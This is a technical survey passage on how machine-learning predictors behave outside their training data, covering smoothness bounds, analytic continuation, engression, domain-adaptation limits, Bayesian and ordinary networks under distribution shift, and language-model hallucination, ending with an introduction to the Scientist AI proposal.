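| 1035 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 1040 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 1050 | 20 | 1 (no limit) |

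The two constants are added because the predictor might fall where the target rises. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions as the largest disagreement, within distance δ of the training range, between two members that agree everywhere on that range. It is 2Lδ for functions with Lipschitz constant L and zero for linear functions. It is infinite for functions that only have to be increasing, because nothing limits how steeply they rise.

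Other versions of this inequality average over queries. According to Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, these typically add to the training error a term that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions. More training data reduces the training error but not this term. The distance also grows with the number of inputs. For example, if a query has 100 independent measurements, each spread evenly over its range, widening every range by 10% moves the distribution by more than half the length of a range.

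Engineers can measure or restrict a network's slope, but they have to assume how steep the target is. Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.01 while the river is below the top of a 5-metre levee and 0.9 once it rises above it. A network trained on levels up to 4.9 metres can be almost flat and answer 0.01 at 5.1 metres. Making the network smoother would not correct this error, because the sudden change is in the target.

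The distance must also reflect how much the answers differ. Suppose the probability that "opening the gates will flood the campsite" is 0.2. Adding "not" after "will" changes the text by one word and raises the probability to 0.8. If distance counts changed words, L_P must be at least 0.6. A network that answers both questions correctly needs an L_Q of at least 0.6 too, so one word away from training the inequality allows an error of 1.2, which is no limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Replacing "campsite" with "camping ground" changes more words but hardly affects the answer. A useful distance would have to put paraphrases close together and negations far apart, so it would already have to reflect much of what the words mean.

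Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply extrapolation uncertainty to text in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. As an example of a distance, they give the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ. Their language model randomly alters the preceding text before it predicts the next word, both in training and in use. They prove that it extrapolates perfectly if either the underlying model or the method of alteration meets certain conditions. Their main method inserts synonyms, which mostly preserves the meaning. They also tried random deletion, which can change the meaning, for example by removing a "not".

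### Analyticity

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Sines, exponentials and ordinary polynomials are all analytic. Two functions that are analytic on the whole line and agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere. Exact answers between 980 and 1030 would therefore determine the answer at 1100. *ANGLE* (2026) uses this result, the identity theorem, to extend predictions of angles beyond the training data.

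Approximate answers are far less useful, as the tenth Chebyshev polynomial, T₁₀, illustrates. On [−1, 1] the k-th polynomial is Tₖ(x) = cos(k arccos x), so it stays between −1 and 1. Elsewhere it follows from the rule

Tₖ₊₁(x) = 2x Tₖ(x) − Tₖ₋₁(x)

which starts from T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x. At x = 2 the rule gives 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362, 1,351, 5,042, 18,817, 70,226 and finally 262,087. The polynomial 0.001·T₁₀(x) therefore never exceeds 0.001 in size on [−1, 1], but it reaches about 262 at x = 2.

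| x | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001·T₁₀(x) | 0.001 | 0.042 | 7.6 | 262 |

In q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability q stays between 0 and 1, but the parameter z can be any real number. Suppose training covers [−1, 1] and the correct probability of "yes" is 0.5 everywhere, so the correct z is 0. A predictor instead uses z = 0.001·T₁₀(x), where T₁₀ is the degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial. Within the training range its probabilities are off by at most 0.00025, and its excess loss is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats. At x = 2, z is about 262, so the predictor gives "yes" a probability that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹¹³.

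Other analytic functions have the same instability. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know an analytic function only approximately on one region, however small the error, its value at any point outside could be anything. If we also assume that the function is bounded on a larger region of the complex plane, an error of ε in the data grows to at most ε^α at a point inside that larger region, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the point.

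For data on [−1, 1], Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, calculate this exponent. They assume that the function is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse around the interval, with foci at −1 and 1 and half-axes that add up to ρ. Then

α(x) = 1 − ln(x + √(x² − 1)) / ln ρ

If ρ = 4, the exponent is 0.5 at x = 1.25, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in training can grow to about 10⁻³, apart from a constant factor. At x = 2 the exponent is only 0.05, and the same error can grow to about 0.5. They show that no other method could do meaningfully better than theirs, which fits a polynomial of much lower degree than the number of samples would allow.

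Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for real queries, but they can be unbounded at complex ones. For instance, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is infinite at z = πi. If a probability rises more steeply with the query, such points lie closer to the real line and the usable ellipse is smaller. Extrapolation is harder in regions of other shapes. For a function bounded on a long strip of half-width 1, Trefethen calculates that the data must be correct to about 45,000 digits to give three correct digits at a distance of 2π from the data.

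Adcock and colleagues show that functions of many variables can be easier to extrapolate if they depend ever more smoothly on the later variables. They train on inputs spread evenly over a box and bound the worst error anywhere in a larger box. Under their conditions, that error falls as a power of the number of training samples. The result does not require a bounded density ratio, so all deployment queries can lie outside the training box.

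The guarantee requires a demanding smoothness condition. If the error is to fall almost in proportion to 1/m with m samples, doubling every range requires a condition about 18 times as strict as widening every range by 10% does. In experiments on the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, errors outside the training range fell as samples were added, though more slowly than errors inside it. However, the theorems cover specially constructed networks that perform no better than the polynomials they imitate, and Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that many problems lack the required smoothness.

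### A shared formula or mechanism

A stronger assumption about structure can make extrapolation stable. Suppose the parameter z is a straight-line function of the query, z = a + bx. Exact answers at x = −1 and x = 1 then determine a and b, and therefore the answer at every x. If the values of z at those two points are each off by up to 0.001, the error at x = 2 is at most 0.002, compared with 262 in the Chebyshev example.

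But several formulas may fit the training data equally well. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree nine. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. A network that receives sin x and cos x as inputs continues the sine wave correctly, because every new x gives a pair of inputs already covered in training. If the polynomial had generated the data, a network with these inputs would extrapolate incorrectly.

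A reused mechanism connects queries in a similar way. Suppose weather makes the bus late only by reducing visibility, and both a snowy morning in training and a foggy morning have a visibility of 200 metres. The two mornings then have the same probability of a late bus, so the snow examples determine the answer for fog. This works only if the network also predicts lateness from visibility alone, because a network with separate calculations for snow and fog could fit the snow examples and still answer anything for fog. The premise itself may also be false. If snow makes the road slippery as well, the network will overestimate delays in fog, and the training loss will not reveal it. (Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for the Scientist AI includes a mechanism-sharing requirement.)

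Other structures apply to new combinations of familiar inputs. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists several with proven guarantees, including images that are sums of separately generated parts, low-rank tables of treatment effects, and interventions that shift the mean of a hidden variable. In the paper's own framework, models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on an unseen one exactly when certain identities between the models also hold there.

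### Engression: using the noise to see past the edge

The method called engression gets information about unseen queries from the noise in the training data. It predicts a numerical outcome, such as the concentration of a pollutant, by learning a whole distribution for each query. The network receives the query x and a random number, and returns one simulated outcome Z. Shen and Meinshausen train it with the energy score, which as a loss is

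E|Y − Z| − ½ E|Z − Z′|

where Y is the real outcome and Z and Z′ are independent simulated outcomes for the same query. The term on the left rewards closeness to the real outcome, and the one on the right rewards variety. For a yes-or-no outcome with target p and forecast q, the left term is p + q − 2pq, the plain-gap penalty that made certain rain the best forecast when p was 0.7. Subtracting q(1 − q), the value of the right term, leaves (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is the expected Brier score. The energy score is strictly proper in general.

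This property alone gives no guarantee beyond the training range. Shen and Meinshausen obtain one by assuming that noise enters before the nonlinear function g:

Y = g(X + η) instead of the usual Y = g(X) + η

Suppose the outcome at x is g(x + η), where g(x) = x²/2 for positive x and the noise η is standard normal, and training queries lie between 0 and 2. The noise exceeds 1 in 16% of cases, so the 84th percentile of the outcome at x is g(x + 1), while the median is g(x). At x = 0.5 the 84th percentile is g(1.5) = 1.125. The median reaches 1.125 at x = 1.5, which shows that the 84th percentile at one query equals the median at a query one unit higher. At x = 2 the 84th percentile is g(3) = 4.5, so the median at x = 3 must also be 4.5, even though x = 3 is outside the training range.

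If the noise entered after the function, the 84th percentile at x = 2 would be g(2) + 1, which contains no information about g(3). Fitting only the median or the mean would also discard that information, even if the noise entered before the function. Shen and Meinshausen prove that noise entering before the function and fitting the full distribution are both necessary when the only other assumption is that g is increasing.

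The main extrapolation theorem for engression assumes symmetric noise of size at most η_max, training queries that extend up to x_max, and a function g that is nonlinear, twice differentiable, and strictly increasing or decreasing. It also assumes that the model class contains the true model and that training reaches the exact minimum. Engression then recovers g at every x up to x_max + η_max, so more noise allows extrapolation farther beyond the training queries. If the noise can take any value, engression recovers g everywhere, while the usual model, which adds noise after applying g, has infinite extrapolation uncertainty.

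The guarantee extends further for the median than for the mean, because the mean also depends on high percentiles, for which the guarantee ends closer to the training range. If the slope of g is at most 1 and the noise is uniform between −2 and 2, the uncertainty one unit past the training range is zero for the median and 0.125 for the mean. It is 1 for ordinary least squares.

Shen and Meinshausen also analyse finite data in an extreme case, where g is quadratic and the training data contain only two distinct queries. Infinitely many quadratics pass through two points, so least squares can be arbitrarily wrong at other queries. Engression recovers all three coefficients with an error proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

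If the noise is added after the function is applied, engression converges instead to a straight line through the two points. If the true curve is x + x² and the training queries are at 1 and 2, the line is 4x − 2, which gives 14 at x = 4, where the correct answer is 20. The answer is unique but wrong because the assumption is false, though a line is a more useful fallback than an arbitrary curve.

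In simulations with four functions, training queries stopped at 2 and the noise rarely exceeded about 2. Over 20 repetitions, engression's median was almost exact up to about 4, as the theorem predicts, and became less accurate beyond that. Networks with the same architecture trained on absolute or squared error gave widely scattered predictions just outside the training range.

Shen and Meinshausen took real data on 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health. They predicted each variable from the other where possible and split the data at five points, training on one side and testing on the other. This gave 590 test configurations. The table shows the percentage of configurations in which each method's squared error outside the training range exceeded the best method's by more than a given amount. The network results are averages over 18 training settings.

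| Excess over the best method | Engression | Least-squares network | Linear regression | Quantile regression forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 83% | 54% | 83% |
| 30% | 14% | 60% | 34% | 62% |
| 100% | 2% | 21% | 11% | 28% |

These results do not confirm the theorem's premise. Most pairs appear in both directions, and unless the relationship is linear, the premise must fail in at least one direction. Linear regression often came second, which suggests that many relationships were nearly straight outside the training range. Engression's tendency to default to a straight line may therefore explain part of its success.

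### Unseen combinations

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) extends the idea to combinations of inputs that vary only one at a time in training, such as drugs tested singly. Suppose one unit of either drug alone raises the median response from 1 to 2.72. One unit of each together would give a median of 4.44 if the effects add, or 7.39 if the response is the exponential of the total dose. The medians from single-drug tests fit both accounts equally well, but the spread of responses can distinguish them. The spread grows with the response if the noise is inside the exponential, but stays constant if the noise is added afterwards.

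Their theory identifies the response to every combination within the ranges tested separately, provided that the interaction part of the model is strictly increasing or decreasing in the noise and several other conditions hold. But Šola and colleagues note that neither their neural networks nor the original engression software explicitly enforces all of these conditions. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to a trained network. They also point out that single-input data cannot easily show whether the model has the right number of interaction terms, so checking this requires test data on combinations.

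### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Many methods for new conditions assume much less structure than engression does. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled queries from the deployment distribution, and must do well in deployment. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three premises for yes-or-no classification:

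- the correct answer to each query is the same in training and deployment (covariate shift);
- the two distributions of queries are similar, as measured by sets on which classifiers from a chosen class disagree;
- a single classifier in that class has a low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift together with similar queries is not enough for a guarantee. Suppose 200 points lie in a row, and a model is trained on the 100 odd-numbered points, all labelled "no", then deployed on the 100 even-numbered ones. The chosen class consists of simple thresholds, which answer "yes" below some point and "no" above it. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the two distributions look nearly identical when compared using this class. Yet the even-numbered points could all be labelled "yes" without changing the training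 data.

The even points could all be "yes" or all be "no". The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answers, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the training and test distributions share no points. This is the fog problem with 100 unseen queries. Ben-David and colleagues add that giving the even points a very small weight in training would not change the result.

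A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a good shared classifier are not enough either if the query distributions differ. An earlier theorem shows that similar queries and a good shared classifier are enough, even without covariate shift. The error in deployment exceeds the error in training by at most the distance between the distributions plus the lowest combined error of any one classifier. If the even points are "yes", every threshold has a combined error of at least 100%, so the bound places no limit on the error in deployment.

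Another of the examples shows that reweighting can make predictions worse. Training queries are spread evenly from 0 to 1, deployment queries come only from the top tenth, and the training labels are "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. The threshold with the lowest training error is 0.7, which classifies the whole top tenth as "no". Reweighting towards the deployment queries moves the threshold to 1, which is always right if the top tenth is "yes" in deployment and always wrong if it is "no". The learner cannot tell from the unlabelled queries which case holds. In this simple version, the "no" case changes the labels between training and deployment, but interleaving odd and even points in the top tenth makes both cases consistent with covariate shift.

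All these results concern learners that have no labelled deployment examples and make no further assumptions. A limit on the slope would rule out the world in which neighbouring points have opposite labels, but using it can require many samples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner that gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed even when the labels obey a Lipschitz condition. The bounded-slope inequality suggests why, because it limits errors only near training queries. It takes five training queries to have one within 0.1 of every point on an interval of length 1. With ten inputs that each range over such an interval, and distance measured by the largest difference in any input, it takes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of the samples can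 be unlabelled deployment queries, which are usually much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

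## What Bayesian and ordinary neural networks answer where the data are silent

A network produces outputs for queries outside its training distribution whether or not a theorem about smoothness or shared structure applies. In exact Bayesian inference, those outputs come from the prior, while in ordinary training they come from the architecture, the starting values of the parameters and the optimizer that updates them.

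### A feature that is always zero

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes late the bus will be:

delay = w₁ × snow + w₂ × fog + noise

Snow is a depth in centimetres, fog is 1 on foggy mornings and 0 on others, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one minute. The model learns directly from a log of past days, and this log happens to contain no foggy morning. Every entry multiplies w₂ by zero, so the likelihood L depends only on w₁. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, Bayes' rule gives

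p(w₁, w₂ | log) ∝ p(w₁) L(w₁) × p(w₂)

The posterior for w₂ is therefore its prior, however long the log is.

Suppose the estimate of w₁ from the log is 3 minutes per centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and tomorrow there will be fog and 2 centimetres of snow. Two analysts agree on everything except the prior for w₂.

| Prior for w₂ | Expected delay | Standard deviation | Probability of more than 10 minutes | The same probability without fog |
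|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.22 | 0.00004 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 2 | 16 | 2.2 | 0.996 | 0.00004 |

Both analysts have applied Bayes' rule exactly, and the log gives no reason to prefer either of them.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, discuss a similar case, in which a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from two inputs, one of which hardly varies in training. The training data then barely distinguish that input's coefficient from the model's constant term, so the posterior allows both high and low values for the coefficient. In the usual framework, an unusual query does not change the posterior for the weights. Slavutsky and Blei instead let the prior depend on the query, so that uncertainty rises when the query differs from the training data in a way that could matter. They report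 better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on synthetic and real data. The improvement comes from the different prior, since the recorded outcomes are the same.

### Missing from the log or missing from training

In the rain example, fog was missing from training, though the log could record it. Here, fog is missing from the log. The two gaps can combine in four ways.

| | Log contains foggy mornings | Log contains none |
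|---|---|---|
| Training asks about fog | The loss leads the network to a target that rests on records | The loss leads the network to a target that rests on the prior |
| Training never asks about fog | Such a target exists, but the loss does not lead the network to it | The target rests on the prior, and the loss does not lead the network to it |

In all four cases, the target posterior is fixed once someone chooses a prior, but the data do much to determine it only in the left column. If an engineer trained one network on each analyst's posterior and included foggy queries, one network would learn to answer 0.22 and the other 0.996, and both would have zero excess loss.

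### Near-exact Bayesian networks on damaged images

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over all its weights. It averages the answers given by every possible setting of the weights, weighted by posterior probability. Most methods approximate this average crudely. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the posterior, and computed the slope from the whole dataset at every step. Each sample took 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and they kept 90 samples per network. When they checked with 1,200 samples, most accuracies hardly changed.

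They compared these networks with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. Ordinary training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero. An earlier study led by Izmailov had found that a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on clean photographs. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinary one.

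The next table gives results for a smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits. The mean-field method approximates the posterior by treating all the weights as independent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Mean-field approximation | Near-exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
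| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The near-exact method came closest to the target posterior, yet it was the least accurate on every kind of damage except the stripe.

The explanation is similar to the one for the unused fog feature. Pixels near the border of these digit images are always black (zero input), so in the Bayesian network the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution. Ordinary training shrinks the same weights towards zero. When noise makes the border pixels nonzero, it has little effect on the ordinary network's output, but each sampled Bayesian network multiplies it by random weights.

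This effect remains after averaging over many samples. In the delay model, averaging would cancel it, because a prior for w₂ with mean zero leaves the expected delay at 6 minutes and only widens the uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues show that Bayesian linear regression generally gives the same expected answer as the single most probable weights. But the hidden units of a neural network are not linear. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, 1 + wc), where c is the brightness of a border pixel and w has a standard normal prior, its average output is 1 at c = 0, 1.76 at c = 3 and 4.51 at c = 10. The average rises because positive values of w can raise the output without limit, while negative ones can lower it only to zero. At w = 0, the most probable value under the prior, the output is 1 for every c.

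The same thing happens in any direction along which the training images do not vary, even if no single pixel is constant. In one test, adding noise along the 50 directions in which the digits vary least hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the ordinary one. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally. Very small training sets also lack variation in many directions. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% and the ordinary one 66.4%, but with 1,000 images they were level.

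To reduce the problem, Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer's weights a prior with little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, this raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with changes in brightness, which required another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small. In a further test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in each training image but not in the test images. The revised prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy on this test from 90.8% to 87.0%.

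Each of these priors defines its own correct posterior. The best posterior for noisy images depends on the noise, and the training images contain none.

The data may constrain weights that look unaffected when examined individually. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) finds that weights in the middle layers of sampled networks closely match their normal priors, while those in the input and output layers do not. But the middle-layer weights remain strongly correlated. The data can determine a combination of weights, such as a sum, while leaving each weight in it almost free.

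### Networks that tie in training and differ elsewhere

The starting weights of an ordinary network are the counterpart to a Bayesian network's prior. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without weight decay, a weight attached to an always-black pixel keeps its starting value, just as the bus network's answer for fog stayed at 0.5. When they drew the starting weights from a narrower range, the trained network performed better on most kinds of damaged images.

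In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.25 a day both when β = 1.25 and D = 1 day and when β = 0.35 and D = 10 days. But about 2% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

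They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one set of pretrained weights, varying the seed and the way they initialized the fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary test images (ImageNet), damaged versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. The spread is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

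| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. Copies with similar average accuracy also gave different answers on many individual images. Two ResNets disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

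The same pattern appeared in systems closer to practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed only in how they started fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. One hundred versions of the language model BERT, trained to judge how similar two sentences are, all had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

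These experiments do not distinguish zero-weight queries from low-weight ones. The copies' scores were only approximately equal, and none had reached the exact minimum of its loss, so some of the variation may come from unfinished training. Still, the seed affected the answers even though it carries no information about eye disease or occupations.

Later studies found the same effect with different methods. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from one network trained on a task with a stream of random pulses, and changes its parameters to find others that also score at least 99% on the training distribution. These networks failed under different conditions. One was the first to lose accuracy as pulses became rare, and another was the only one to fail when pulses became strong. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification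 in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds in the test of whether one model beats another, so the test requires more evidence.

Some behaviour outside the training distribution hardly depends on the random seed. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one whose architecture guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle. In five independently trained pairs, the ordinary network got worse at unfamiliar angles and the equivariant one did not. The architecture determined behaviour that the training examples left open, and this helped because the task has the same symmetry.

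### Drift towards one constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of networks trained in the usual way often move towards a constant, although nobody designed them to. This constant is the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. Under log loss, it assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data.

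For the bus network it would be the average probability of a late bus:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

A network that followed this pattern would output a probability of about 0.64 for fog. The correct probability is 0.7, so the divergence would be only 0.008 nats. But the network would also output 0.64 if the correct probability were 0.05, and the divergence would then be 0.79 nats.

Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets with three losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's answers were to the constant answer that minimizes average training loss.

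They traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Trained layers respond mainly to the patterns that training inputs produce, so the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

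Engineers can use this. In one test, a network earned 1 point for a correct classification, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its best constant prediction is a set of class frequencies. It earned much less on unfamiliar images, although the two networks did about equally well on familiar ones.

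Kang and colleagues report that the drift fails for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they cannot fully explain when it holds. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) report a further limit in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, and found that the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, determined how the networks behaved outside that range.

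- With ReLU, the max(0, ·) function used above, the network continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6. At x = 6 this gives roughly 27, where the correct answer is 36.
- With sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it kept growing on both sides. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the correct answer is 40,000.

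Rocha and colleagues conclude that drift towards a constant is typical of networks with many inputs, bounded outputs or normalization layers, and that networks without these features tend to diverge. They also cite a result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, because the score behind the probability grows linearly. The Gaussian inference network also became overconfident away from its simulations.

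The architecture can rule out divergence. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that a single layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, is enough to keep extrapolation stable. Theory can sometimes also predict the outputs themselves. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for the output of a convolutional network that restores a degraded image from small patches. The researchers trained a network on faces and tested it on pictures of animals and vehicles. The formula matched the network's output closely at high noise levels. At low noise levels the match was somewhat worse than on faces, which the researchers attribute to such images being very improbable under the training distribution.

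### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of the desired behaviour. The fine-tuning examples can include questions about things the model never learned in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these examples largely determine how the model later answers other unfamiliar questions.

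A model that cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. Because it lacks the knowledge to tell these questions apart, its best guess is again a constant, the distribution of their labels. They are not zero-weight queries, because fine-tuning includes others of the same kind.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model did on it. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions had only B and C as answers, half each. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

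With trivia questions, they changed the labels of unfamiliar training examples to "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. A comparison model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and how often it gave that reply did not depend on how familiar the question was.

Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. A random guess among four options therefore scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the penalty for abstaining was also 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty.

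The researchers used this to make longer answers more accurate. They trained a reward model, which scores another model's answers, on data in which unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. The reward model then gave low scores to unfamiliar claims. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% without reinforcement learning. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

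According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), several studies have found that models struggle to learn new facts in fine-tuning. One of them also found that once a model learns such facts, it may make more errors about things it already knew.

A model can also do worse than a blind guess. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tests models on invented people who did not appear in training, and compares their loss with that of a predictor with no knowledge of the individual. If ten birthplaces are equally common, this predictor gives each a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30 nats. A model that gives 0.91 to an arbitrary city and 0.01 to each of the others has an expected loss of 4.15 nats. The paper treats a loss above this predictor's as the sign of a hallucination, a confident false answer.

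*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to grading. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The paper proposes changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on concepts that do not exist, and finds that the models behave much as they do with concepts that are rare in their training data. The mathematical difference between zero weight and low weight in the training distribution may therefore be hard to see in a model's behaviour.

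### Patterns that no score can certify

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies small transformers trained to label strings of parentheses as true or false. A network can label every training example correctly by checking that the parentheses are properly nested, or by checking only that there are as many opening as closing ones. The training set contains no strings on which these two rules disagree, such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not nested. On a test set of only such strings, a network that learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that learned the counting rule scores 0%.

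If a Bayesian and an ordinary neural network give the same probabilities on the training strings, they get the same training score under every scoring rule, even if they differ on other strings. The architecture or the order of the examples may favour one way of extending those probabilities to new strings, perhaps very reliably, but whether it is the right one depends on what the strings are for.

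Choosing the network that does best on one unusual test set also doesn't guarantee that it will do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how well networks trained from different random seeds provably withstand small changes to their inputs. The networks that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but on images of frost on Mars, the correlation between two test sets was as low as 31%.

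The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the training score. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues note that forecasters use measurements of the virus in patients to estimate D, the length of time people stay infectious. Adding 1/D to the growth rate β − 1/D, which comes from the case counts, then gives β.

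## The 2025 Scientist AI proposal and its claim of one correct answer per query

The Scientist AI proposal would supply much of this missing information from explicit theories of how the world works. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published it in February 2025 as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals, will come to pursue goals that nobody chose. They instead propose a system that only estimates probabilities. Scientists could use it to compare hypotheses, and companies could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

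The system has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects, ideally each in proportion to its posterior probability. An inference machine, the predictor, receives a question with its context and returns the probability of an answer. Both parts would use neural networks. The proposal separates them because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games simulated from those rules. The inference machine could likewise train on examples simulated from the theories.

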